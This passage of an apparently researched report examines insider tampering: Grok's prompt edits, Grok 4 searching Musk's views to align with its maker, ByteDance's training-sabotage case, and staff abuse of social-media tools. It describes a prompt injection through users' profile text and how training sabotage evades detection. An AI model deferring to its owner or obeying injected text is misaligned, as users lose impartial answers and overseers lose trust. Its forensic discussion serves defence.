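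The fullest text of that account is on *Groks instructies*, an unofficial Dutch page, and Willison (2025) quoted part of it at the time with the same wording. According to xAI, engineers updated the code that feeds the reply bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The update unexpectedly added a block of retired instructions to the model's input. Staff noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and switched off the bot on X at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update.

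To find the cause, the engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see whether the fault disappears. They blamed three lines of the prompt, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI wrote that together these lines made the chatbot echo any hatred already in a thread. The company deleted the old instructions and tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the fault. It also added monitoring and checks before release, and said it would publish the new prompt.

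NPR had already traced the output to a different cause, the line about politically incorrect claims, and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) linked it to the same weekend update. The timing gives some support to xAI, since the public line was added over the weekend and the notorious posts came after the update on Monday night. But xAI removed that line on the same Tuesday that it switched off the bot, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two fixes. xAI named the lines it blamed without publishing results from its experiments, and their wording does not appear in the prompt history it had put on GitHub.

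In its July statements, xAI blamed no individual and described the return of the old text as an accident, so the event does not look like tampering. It does bear on the promises xAI made in May. The text reached the model through a software update, so a rule requiring review of prompt edits might never have applied. The faulty code ran overnight, and xAI said it noticed the replies only in the morning. It did not say whether the round-the-clock team was working by then.

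### Testing the rogue-employee account

The claim that an employee acted without permission in February and again in May rests on xAI's word, and the company investigated itself. As of October 2026, no outside investigator appears to have published a report on either edit, and xAI does not appear to have released a log of them, though regulators or courts may hold nonpublic records. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* noted that xAI had given no names and no technical detail about what changed in May or how the edit got through. VentureBeat thought the evidence was consistent with a political stunt, a disgruntled employee or an experiment gone wrong.

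xAI probably has better evidence than it has shown. It dated the May edit to within minutes, so it must have had some record of the change, and such records normally tie an edit to an account. There are decent reasons to withhold a name, since a public accusation over this subject could bring threats. But xAI could have published the text of the edit, the time of the repair, the way round the review and the seniority of the person involved without identifying anybody.

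Some facts favour the company's version. Admitting that one person could bypass review is embarrassing for a company that wants people to trust its chatbot. A firm inventing a cover story might have blamed a software fault instead, since nobody outside could have disproved it. The edit also pushed South Africa into answers about baseball and cartoons, which even brief testing would have exposed. This suggests that somebody made it alone and in a hurry.

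The same facts fit other explanations, such as an employee skipping the tests to carry out a hasty order from above. The time of the change, which prompted jokes about Musk's sleeping habits, doesn't show who made it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out that he was travelling in the Middle East with Trump and that it was early afternoon in Qatar. The word "unauthorized" doesn't rule him out either, because xAI could truthfully have written that somebody had circumvented the review process even if that person was Musk or someone acting for him.

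The February and May statements also describe different failures. Reviewers reportedly missed the change in February, and someone bypassed review in May. More careful review might have stopped the first edit, but not the second.

### Whether the slants reflected Musk's wishes

Critics suspected from the start that Grok's slants came from its owner, and the events around the May edit lend some support to that suspicion. On 13 May Musk shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses beside a South African road marked murdered white farmers, and added "So many crosses". According to Gizmodo, when users asked Grok whether the claim was true, it replied that the monument commemorates murdered farmers of every race. The next day, Grok began repeating Musk's theme. The subject was also in the news because the Trump administration had just resettled a group of white South Africans in the United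 States.

Gizmodo suspects Musk but concedes that it has no proof. It also suggests that workers may have seen Grok correct their boss and decided to bias it in his favour. Babuschkin gave much the same explanation for the February incident. An employee who did this would be breaking the rules while serving the owner, so the "rogue employee" and "Musk's wishes" explanations may be compatible.

The Decoder reported in May that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump had stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction in February, and that tests in April no longer produced the earlier criticism, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder thought xAI might be steering the model by other means, such as further training. When someone asked for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point", without confirming or denying that xAI used them. A routine model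 update or different search results could also have changed the answers, and outsiders cannot easily tell these causes apart by testing the model.

Less is uncertain about the July update, because Musk openly announced its political direction and xAI carried it out. After Grok answered, correctly, that right-wing political violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence in the United States since 2016, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. xAI then instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased, and Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that the update was meant to address what Musk called a "center-left bias". Grok went on to praise Hitler, which forced xAI to switch off its reply bot and apologise in public. Musk's promise doesn't show that he wanted that result, but the older lines that xAI blamed for it had been company instructions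 at some point, since they were later retired.

The Independent's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, which relays a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, quotes Musk's former partner Ashley St. Clair saying he is "intimately involved" with Grok's programming and outputs. Anonymous former employees told the Post that from about May and June 2025 he spent long hours at xAI's offices pressing staff to raise user engagement. St. Clair was suing xAI and fighting Musk for custody of their son, and the employees were talking about sexual content, not political prompts. These accounts make it more plausible that Musk could have ordered a prompt edit, but they do not connect him to any particular one.

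Babuschkin, however, denied that Musk had any part in the February change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* observes that Grok has often contradicted Musk's politics, including on immigration and transgender issues. Its replies have also called his gestures at Trump's inauguration "Fascism" and said that he deserved the death penalty. Either Musk was not trying to control these answers or he could not do so reliably. The second is credible because a few lines in a prompt are a crude way to change the opinions a model has learned from its training data.

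In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Devin Kim, who had worked on Grok's post-training, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. The complaint chiefly blames xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, not Musk, according to *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026). It also accuses Ba of ignoring Musk's direction to obey the law and put safety processes in place, as eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* reports. Kim's allegations concern safety testing and do not identify who edited the prompts. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, had not publicly responded when Mullick wrote.

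### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, one day after it had switched off the bot on X. Within two days users noticed that the new model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a contested question. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch saw the same behaviour on other subjects, including immigration. The Decoder reported that a question about the best type of mango set off no such search.

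The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behavior on his first attempt, when he asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer (Willison, 2025). The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model ran several ordinary searches and gave a long comparison of the arguments.

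Willison looked for an instruction that would explain why Grok consulted Musk's views. He had Grok repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt did contain the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI had just removed from Grok 3. His best guess was that the model, built to hold no opinions of its own, connected the name Grok with xAI and xAI with Musk, and so searched for his views. He thought there was a good chance this was unintended.

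On 15 July xAI gave almost the same explanation. The company wrote that when the model was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison found the change on GitHub.

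This is the best evidence that Grok could favour its owner without anyone secretly editing a prompt. It is not conclusive, because searching the prompts cannot show what xAI rewarded in training, which might have taught the model to defer to its maker. But the tendency was visible in the model's displayed reasoning, it depended on the wording of the question, and xAI acted against it within days. Treating an answer that flatters Musk as proof of tampering would have been a mistake here, or at least would have led to blaming the wrong person.

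### Explanations for later failures

Grok's failures continued after July 2025, but the explanations given for several of them did not involve staff. Late in 2025 the chatbot ranked Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus Christ. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*, Musk blamed some of its controversial responses on "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to draw out such answers. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X investigated racist posts Grok had produced in response to users' prompts. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes nonsensical responses in August 2026 to a technical glitch.

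Earlier that month, users had discovered that Grok would repeat their profile text word for word, and they filled their profiles with false accusations against Musk and calls for his murder. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the only explanation, prompt injection, came from the chatbot, and that neither xAI nor Musk issued a formal statement. The screenshots support that explanation because they show Grok repeating outsiders' words unchanged. No comparable public evidence shows who wrote the February and May 2025 edits, and asking Grok will not produce any.

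## The sabotage of model training at ByteDance in 2024

Like xAI, ByteDance blamed an insider for tampering, but it also took him to court, where he could respond. The company accused Tian Keyu, a Peking University student and an intern in its commercial products and technology department, of sabotaging a research project's training runs in the summer of 2024. He denied it at the time. By October 2026 he had lost the case and admitted shutting down another intern's program, a less serious offence than the one ByteDance described.

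### From dismissal to lawsuit

ByteDance set out its accusation in a notice to all staff on 5 November 2024. According to the Taiwanese news report *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* (UDN), which summarises the notice, Tian was unhappy with how his team divided its resources, and in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the training runs of one of the team's research projects. ByteDance ended his internship in August. It also reported him to his university and to two Chinese associations that promote professional ethics, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

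The public learned of the case in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media. On 19 October ByteDance confirmed on Toutiao, its news platform, that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The company did not name him.

Tian repeatedly denied the accusation. A ByteDance insider told Yicai, a Chinese business news service, that Tian had blamed another intern and reported defamation to the police. UDN reports that he also told a WeChat group he had left the company after publishing his paper.

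In late November the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted ByteDance's civil suit. The company asked for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* notes that suing an intern, and for so much, is unusual in China. Insiders told the Chinese press that ByteDance had first left the matter to the university and sued because Tian would not accept that he had done wrong.

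Almost all of this comes from ByteDance, through its statement, its staff notice or unnamed insiders. Tian did not immediately answer Reuters' emails.

### Thousands of chips or one research project

The rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips used to train models) and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called both figures "seriously exaggerated". It said the interference had affected one research project of its commercial technology team, but not the company's commercial projects, online services or large models. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, also quotes the company as saying that the intern had never worked in its AI Lab.

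Some of the international coverage blurred these distinctions. Rogelberg's headline presented US$10 million in damage as fact, although the article attributed the figure to social media posts and reported the denial. Reuters described an attack on infrastructure for training large language models, although ByteDance had said those models were unaffected.

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, running 8,000 GPUs continuously through June and July would cost about $23 million. The rumoured loss is therefore about the cost of 8,000 GPUs producing nothing useful for two months. ByteDance's claim of $1.1 million would pay for about 375 GPUs over the same period, a plausible number for a research project. Lawyers cited by TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, thought the claim matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

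ByteDance had reason to understate the damage in October, when it was reassuring customers and investors, and to overstate it in November, when it was asking a court for money. Even so, it claimed far less than the rumours suggested. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes an anonymous commenter on the Toutiao post, who wrote that the sabotage had wasted several months of the team's research without directly affecting products. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is compatible with ByteDance's statement. An estimate of the cost of computing time would also leave out the months that researchers spent on results they could not trust.

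### The judgment and the admission

Bloomberg interviewed Tian in October 2026 because investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company. ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that the court found Tian in breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (roughly $75,000) and made him forfeit all his wages. The summary gives neither the date of the judgment nor the court's reasoning.

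The payment is one-sixteenth of what ByteDance asked for, excluding the wages. The court did not necessarily value the damage at 500,000 yuan, because ByteDance may have failed to prove the rest of its losses, or Tian's contract may have limited what he owed. ByteDance had reportedly sued for losses from a civil wrong, but the court reportedly found that Tian broke his contract. A court could find this without deciding whether he had planted damaging code.

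Tian now accepts that he acted wrongly. By his account, he bypassed the normal procedure and shut down a program that another intern was running, to free computing power for other researchers. He described this as tit for tat and said he would handle it more wisely today. UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* gives the same motive, but both accounts come from one interview, so their agreement supports only what he told Bloomberg. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, a Hong Kong report that reached its readers through several other outlets, instead reports that he disrupted work he thought less valuable than his own so that he could use the chips himself.

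Tian's admission contradicts his 2024 denials, and he had little to gain by inventing it. But he has a reason to give the mildest version of events, since he is building a company and recruiting staff. Stopping a program also fits poorly with what ByteDance described. It is sudden and visible, and the system's records will often show which account gave the command. The 2024 reports described code that made a model's results rise and fall unpredictably, so that it never reached the expected quality, while a technical team known as AML could not find the cause. If those reports are right, Tian has admitted only part of what happened. However, they do not identify who supplied that detail, and ByteDance has not published the code.

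### Why sabotage looks like ordinary failure

Most researchers whose training run goes wrong have no reason to suspect a colleague. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs of identical code can finish with different scores. If a model's score typically varies by about one point between runs, and tampering lowers it by one point on average, a single poor result is almost no evidence of tampering. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the team would need about 17 runs with the tampering and 17 without it. That may be feasible for a small model, but not for a run that occupies hundreds of chips for weeks.

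Sabotage is harder to detect in research because the team is testing something new. When an established product suddenly deteriorates, engineers know that it used to work, but a new training method has no such history. If it scores badly, the team naturally concludes that the idea was poor and moves on without looking for another cause. The company then loses a possibly good idea as well as the computing time.

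Innocent faults also produce these symptoms. The size of each adjustment to the weights depends on the learning rate. If this rate is too high, the model's error can fluctuate or grow without limit. A saboteur could raise it secretly, but researchers also choose bad values by mistake. A faulty chip can return wrong numbers, a damaged file can give the model meaningless data, and a colleague's legitimate update to a shared library can change how everyone's code behaves. These causes are far more common than sabotage, so a sensible team checks them first.

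Tampering that works only some of the time is even harder to find. If the code interferes with one run in three, an engineer who repeats a failed run will probably see it succeed, and may blame a temporary hardware fault. The fluctuating results reported at ByteDance are consistent with intermittent tampering or with an unstable training method. A saboteur on the team can also mislead the investigation. According to a 2024 rumour that ByteDance never confirmed, the intern attended meetings about the damage while "pretending to be clueless".

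Careful records make it easier to tell sabotage from accidental faults. A team can repeat the failed run with the same code, data and random starting point, on machines and storage that colleagues cannot alter. If the fault disappears, something in the original environment caused it. Comparing hashes of the files the failed run used with those of the approved versions may then show what changed. It also helps to look at which runs fail. Hardware faults tend to recur on a particular machine and ordinary bugs in a particular version of the code, whereas sabotage keeps affecting the same person or project, even after that person changes machines and rewrites the code. None of this works without a record of what the team ran, and researchers who change their code several times a day often keep poor records.

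### Shared computers and an experienced intern

AI researchers usually share a cluster, a large pool of computers that runs many people's jobs at once. A program called a scheduler decides whose job runs next. Chips are scarce, so stopping a colleague's job can directly benefit whoever is waiting. Both Tian and ByteDance describe a conflict over computing resources. Yicai also quotes the head of an unnamed AI institution, who thought the dispute was partly about technical direction. ByteDance has not confirmed this.

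Clusters usually have shared storage where teams keep datasets, libraries and checkpoints. Anyone who can write to a shared folder may be able to change what other people run. UDN reported in 2024 that Tian wrote destructive code into a model that colleagues shared. This is possible because files in some common checkpoint formats can run commands when a program opens them, so a researcher who loads a colleague's weights may also run his code. Formats that hold only numbers prevent this, and read-only copies of shared files prevent other kinds of tampering.

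Tian spent three years as an intern at ByteDance, according to ITHome. *《中國要聞》字節起訴前實習生惡意攻擊內部模型，索償８００萬*, a Hong Kong news report from etnet, dates his research internships at ByteDance and SenseTime, another AI company, to 2019. In December 2024, while the lawsuit was pending, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave a best paper award to work on image generation with Tian as the first of five authors. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department had produced it with Peking University. An intern doing research at that level needs much the same computing access as a permanent employee, so restricting access by job title would either stop the research or leave the opening for sabotage in place.

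It is unclear which controls failed, because ByteDance has not said what permissions Tian used, whether anyone had to approve his code or how investigators identified him. If he changed files directly on the cluster, code review might never have applied. ByteDance dismissed him within about two months of the earliest alleged tampering, fairly quickly for a fault that was reportedly so hard to trace, but other companies can learn little from this without knowing how he was identified.

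The consequences may not deter others much. TechNode reported in 2024 that ByteDance could pursue criminal charges if the evidence showed intentional damage, but the accounts from October 2026 mention only the civil judgment. By contrast, a Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of an AI team's files from a shared cluster, also in 2024, was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). Tian's new company is valued at $200 million and employs other former ByteDance staff. A less celebrated researcher might have found it much harder to recover after his employer reported his dismissal to his university and to industry groups.

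ByteDance's statement that its large models were not harmed is only partly reassuring. The company may have kept those models on separate systems that an intern in the commercial department could not reach. Tian may also have had no reason to touch them, since his quarrel was with people in his own team. Only separate systems would protect the company from an intern with a different grievance.

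## Staff interventions in social media ranking and accounts

Three years before it accepted ByteDance's suit against Tian, a Beijing court sent another ByteDance employee to prison for selling places on a list of trending topics. Social networks have long given staff tools for deleting posts, restoring accounts and promoting videos, and reports of staff misusing them for money go back to at least 2012. These cases are probably the closest existing record of what insiders do with such access to a system that millions of people use. The record is patchy because it consists mostly of press reports and company statements, with only a few court documents.

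| Case | What the tool was for | Reported motive | How it came out | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2012 | Deleting forum posts | Bribes | Baidu noticed odd deletions | Dismissed four people and reported three to the police |
| Twitter, November 2017 | Disabling accounts | None established | Donald Trump's account vanished | Restored it after 11 minutes and began a review |
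| Douyin, 2019–2020 | Promoting content | Bribes | Douyin says it found out itself | The case went to the police and the courts |
| Meta, reported in November 2022 | Restoring lost accounts | Bribes and favours | A newspaper reported a year of dismissals | Told staff to stop using the tool |
| TikTok, reported in January 2023 | Promoting videos | Favours to friends, partners and themselves | Staff and documents reached a reporter | Defended the tool |
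| Twitter, February 2023 | Ranking posts | The owner wanted a larger audience | Users saw it and staff talked | Reduced the boost, while the owner denied it |

### Deleting, disabling and restoring

In July 2012 Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, noticed suspicious deletions on its Postbar forum, according to iTnews' *Chinese search giant fires staff in bribery scandal*. It dismissed four employees and reported three of them to the police, who arrested them on suspicion of taking bribes. A spokeswoman put the sums at "tens of thousands of yuan" in the BBC's *Baidu workers arrested for 'deleting posts for money'*. Cao (2012), in *Baidu fires four for deleting posts*, reports that Baidu's professional ethics committee then emailed more than 16,000 staff, saying the four had deleted posts at the request of other corporations. Baidu already had a rule against this. The reports from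 that August mention no convictions.

In Twitter's best-known case, one worker deactivated Trump's personal account for 11 minutes on 2 November 2017. Twitter first blamed "human error" by an employee. Two hours later, it said a customer-support worker had done it on their last day (Benton Institute, *Rogue Twitter employee deactivated President Trump’s personal account on last day*). The company later described the worker as a contractor supplied by another firm (Davis 2017, *Trump Account Deactivation Raises Twitter Security Questions*). Near the end of the month, Bahtiyar Duysak, a German man in his twenties, told TechCrunch that he was the worker (Fortune 2017).

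Support staff need to be able to disable accounts so that the platform can remove impostors and abusers. The same permission evidently covered a sitting president's account, and one person could use it alone. Twitter announced a full internal review and promised steps to prevent a repeat.

In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that over the previous year Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors for improperly taking over users' accounts. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022), some were security guards at Meta's buildings who had access to an internal tool called Oops, short for Online Operations. Some workers allegedly took thousands of dollars in bribes from hackers. Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* adds that the Journal interviewed companies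 that charged users for access to insiders willing to break Meta's policy to retrieve an account.

Staff typically used Meta's Oops tool to restore the accounts of friends, relatives and VIPs, according to Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'*. TechSpot also lists help for friends and family among the incidents under investigation. The tool worked the same way whatever the reason for using it, so to identify abuse Meta would have needed to know whether the account really belonged to the person asking and whether anyone had paid. Checking this became harder as access to the tool spread and staff used it more. Meta eventually told its employees to stop using Oops.

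### TikTok's heating button

Forbes reported in January 2023 that staff at TikTok and ByteDance could push a chosen video into users' feeds until it reached a set number of views, a practice they called "heating". The company used it to attract influencers and brands, and internal documents set out a policy for it. PetaPixel's *TikTok Admits Its Own Employees Can Decide What Videos Go Viral* (2023) reports that employees could decide for themselves what content fitted the guidelines, and that heated videos, unlike advertisements, were not labelled.

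Some TikTok employees broke company policy by heating, or manually boosting, their own videos or those of friends and partners. One such video received more than three million views, according to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. Deseret News reports that TikTok paid registered creators for popular videos, so such a favour could be worth money even if nobody offered a bribe.

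TikTok replied that only a few people in the United States could approve videos for promotion there, and that these made up about 0.002% of videos in users' main feeds. An internal document put promoted, or "heated", videos at 1 to 2% of all daily views. Both figures can be right if TikTok's is a share of distinct videos and the document's is a share of views. In that case, if the figures also describe similar markets, a heated video received roughly 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The figures conflict if TikTok counted each appearance of a video in a feed.

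The reply neither disputed that staff had misused the tool nor promised to withdraw it. ByteDance also had a warning more than two years earlier, when its Chinese app Douyin discovered that staff were selling places in its trending topics.

### Bribery cases in China

The Douyin case has the fullest court record of any of these. According to Sixth Tone's *ByteDance Employee Jailed for Charging Users to Boost Their Posts*, Wang Yudi, whose job was to promote content, took 9,050 yuan from a user in July 2019 to make the user's content appear among the trending topics. His bribes over 2019 and 2020 totaled just over 585,000 yuan ($91,800), and he gave 220,100 yuan of that to a colleague, Zhang Kaiying, for her help. In November 2021 the Haidian District Court in Beijing sentenced Wang to 18 months in prison, gave Zhang a 12-month suspended sentence, and fined each of them 20,000 yuan.

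Douyin told Sixth Tone that it had discovered the misconduct in May 2020, before the two employees confessed to the police. Its spokeswoman also said that real-time discussion generated the trending topics and that staff did not choose them manually. Ge's *Two ByteDance employees receive prison sentences for illegally promoting content for profit* describes the two as convicted of placing content in the trending topics, which is hard to reconcile with the spokeswoman's statement unless staff could alter the list's inputs.

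Haidian is home to many internet companies, and its court has since reported hearing 127 criminal cases of corruption among internet company staff between 2020 and 2024, worth more than 305 million yuan. Large firms were involved in 93 of them (Qin, 2025, *Corruption Among Employees of Major Tech Firms Rivals Government Officials*). Most of this was not tampering, since the total includes embezzlement and crooked catering contracts. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Court Sounds Alarm About Corruption in Big Tech* (2025), staff abused their control over a platform's resources or its review process in 39 cases, worth more than 67 million yuan. In one, a man who managed streamers for a short-video platform took 3 million yuan from four of them and was sentenced to five years in prison.

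Newer evidence, from late 2025 and 2026, also consists of totals with few case histories. A Shanghai court with jurisdiction over about half the city's courts reviewed 351 commercial bribery cases from 2020 to 2024, 28 of them from internet businesses. DLA Piper's *Shanghai court publishes white paper on commercial bribery offenses* (2026) reports that bribes in this sector often concerned the allocation of traffic, ranking recommendations and access to data. The court blamed the bribery on employees' control over both the rules and the information about how the rules worked.

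*Tencent disclosure reveals bribery, embezzlement probes* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, dismissed more than 90 people for misconduct in 2025 and referred more than 20 to the police. Dao Insights' *China’s tech giants are closing ranks on corruption* reports 120 dismissals and 14 criminal referrals at ByteDance in one quarter, and fewer in the next. These disclosures combine ranking and account abuse with ordinary fraud, so they show that misconduct is common but not how often anyone altered what users saw.

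The Haidian court figures cover only bribery, embezzlement and misappropriation of funds. An employee who lowered a politician's ranking out of political belief, and took no money for it, would not appear in them, so they cannot show that greed is the usual motive for tampering.

### The boost that the owner ordered

On Sunday 12 February 2023, Elon Musk and President Biden both posted about the Super Bowl. Biden's post received nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's just over 9.1 million. Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, flew back to the company's offices that night. At 2:36 on Monday morning, his cousin James Musk asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform".

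Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, reports that about 80 people worked on the problem after Musk's deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix it. By Monday afternoon, Twitter had deployed code that let all of Musk's posts past the filters that normally select what people see. The code also multiplied his posts' ranking score by 1,000 and exempted his account from a rule that stops any one person from flooding the feed. The multiplier was labeled a "power user multiplier" in the code, but it applied only to Musk. By one internal estimate, over 90% of his followers were then seeing his posts. Millions of people who did not follow him saw them too.

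A real fault may have been reducing the reach of Musk's posts. Some engineers estimated that his posts were appearing only about half as often as Twitter's rules implied, and others thought his reach was lower because many people had blocked or muted him. Correcting such a fault would have been ordinary maintenance and would have helped anyone else it affected, whereas a fixed multiplier for one account leaves the fault in place and helps no one else.

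Musk denied the story in a post that Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* reproduces. He said a review of his likes and views over six months showed it to be false, and he acknowledged only a brief bug. A boost lasting a few days could easily go unnoticed in six months of figures. Platformer's account also fits what users saw on Monday, when a dozen or more of his posts and replies filled their feeds. Platformer reported that the multiplier was still in place on Tuesday, at some value below 1,000.

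Musk's multiplier was technically similar to what TikTok's staff did for their spouses, since in both cases someone inside the company made a chosen account's posts outrank the rest. The TikTok employees broke a rule, but the engineers who wrote the multiplier were following instructions from the man who ran the company, so requiring a colleague's approval would not have stopped them. xAI's statement about the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt left open whether someone in charge had ordered that change too.

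Musk treated the leak as the offence, calling the story "bogus", blaming a "disgruntled employee" and saying that Twitter would sue (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*). If nobody had been willing to talk, outsiders would have noticed something strange that Monday but had only the company's explanation for it. A leak was more likely because 80 engineers were involved, whereas disabling Trump's account did not require that many people.

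### Motives, discovery and the controls that followed

Nearly every tool in these cases had a proper use, and the people who abused it had permission to access it. Several cases involved contractors, including Twitter's support worker, Meta's security guards and some of the people involved in TikTok's heating decisions. Companies had given powerful tools to people with little stake in the business, and Duysak still had access on the last day of his contract. AI developers take a similar risk when outside firms supply their training data.

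Staff acted for money or favours in most of the cases, though bribery may be overrepresented because prosecutors look for it. Twitter's 2017 case does not fit this pattern, since no report describes a payment.

Companies found some of these cases themselves. Baidu noticed the deletions, Douyin says it caught Wang and Zhang, and Meta had been disciplining people for about a year before the newspaper wrote about it. Heating and Musk's multiplier became public because staff talked to reporters, and their companies had approved both, at least in their official form. Internal controls may find employees who sell access, but they are not designed to report practices that management wants.

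Even for bribery, the companies' record probably looks better than it is, because they can't announce cases they never notice. Caixin's digest of the Haidian paper says many schemes ran for years and that anonymous tips often exposed them. It adds that companies settle many cases internally to avoid legal costs and bad publicity.

Meta's remedy was the most drastic, and presumably left some users with no quick way to recover an account. TikTok pointed to the small number of people who could approve a promotion in the United States. This is closer to a real control, but it is hard to reconcile with the reports that staff applied the guidelines on their own judgement. Baidu restated its rule. The Chinese companies now rely heavily on punishment and publicity. The digest's advice to companies, which accompanied the Haidian figures, includes regular job rotation, training and monitoring. The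 Shanghai court recommended outside audits and safe channels for whistleblowers.

There is no good evidence that any of this works. Tencent reported more than 100 cases in 2024 and more than 70 in 2025, which could mean less misconduct or less detection. In the 2017 case, the simplest remedy would have been to require a second person's approval before disabling any of the few accounts whose loss would make international news. This would add little work because support staff rarely need to disable a president's account. Requiring approval for every ordinary password problem would be slow, which is presumably why companies build tools like Oops.

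### Where models differ from platforms

An account action is a single event with a time, a target and usually a victim. When Trump's account went down, anyone could see that it was gone, and Twitter could find out who had done it and restore it. If an insider instead adds a few hundred examples to a chatbot's training data to make it favour one painkiller, each answer may look like a reasonable opinion, so no user is in a position to complain. The bias shows only when many answers are compared, and undoing it is slow.

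Ranking falls somewhere in between. Platformer notes that such systems weigh hundreds or thousands of signals, which makes it almost impossible to say exactly who sees what. Musk's audience also varied widely. One post that Tuesday received a reported 118.4 million impressions and the next 49.9 million, while some from earlier in the month had fewer than 8 million. People noticed the multiplier because it was enormous. If the engineers had raised his score by a fifth, the effect would have been indistinguishable from that variation, and only the code or an employee who spoke up could have revealed it. Tampering with a model's training is more like this smaller boost than like the 11-minute account deactivation in 2017.

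The comparison with social media works better for system prompts. A prompt edit comes from one account at one time, and outsiders can quickly notice the effects of a careless one, as they did with Grok's replies about South Africa. A careful edit, such as an instruction to mention a sponsor's product only when relevant, would be harder for outsiders to spot, but the company could still find it.

In some respects, AI developers can guard against insider tampering more easily than social media platforms can. Far fewer people can change a model's training data than could use Oops, and those changes are much rarer than account resets. A platform that handles thousands of legitimate resets cannot examine each one closely, but a developer could choose to examine every change to its post-training data. However, one successful change to a model reaches everybody who uses it, while a hijacked account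 mostly harms its owner.

People who bribe platform staff may also try to bribe AI company staff. Merchants and streamers in China already pay platform staff for visibility, and a chatbot's recommendations of shops, medicines or software have similar value. No public case yet involves an AI company employee selling a model's recommendations. In such a case, investigators at Baidu or Douyin would recognise the payments, but they would have no deleted post or boosted video to link them to.

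## What court cases, surveys and company disclosures show

Nobody publishes a count of staff who tamper with AI systems, although Chinese courts have counted the bribery cases that reached them. Any estimate has to start from prosecutions for sabotaging ordinary software, general collections of insider incidents, and what AI developers choose or are required to disclose.

### Prosecuted sabotage of ordinary software

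Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) relays a local report that it was Eaton, which makes power management equipment. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he wrote code that kept starting new tasks without ending old ones until the servers crashed. He also deleted colleagues' profile files and planted a "kill switch" that would lock everyone out if his own account stopped working. When the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop on 9 September 2019, the switch locked out thousands of users worldwide.

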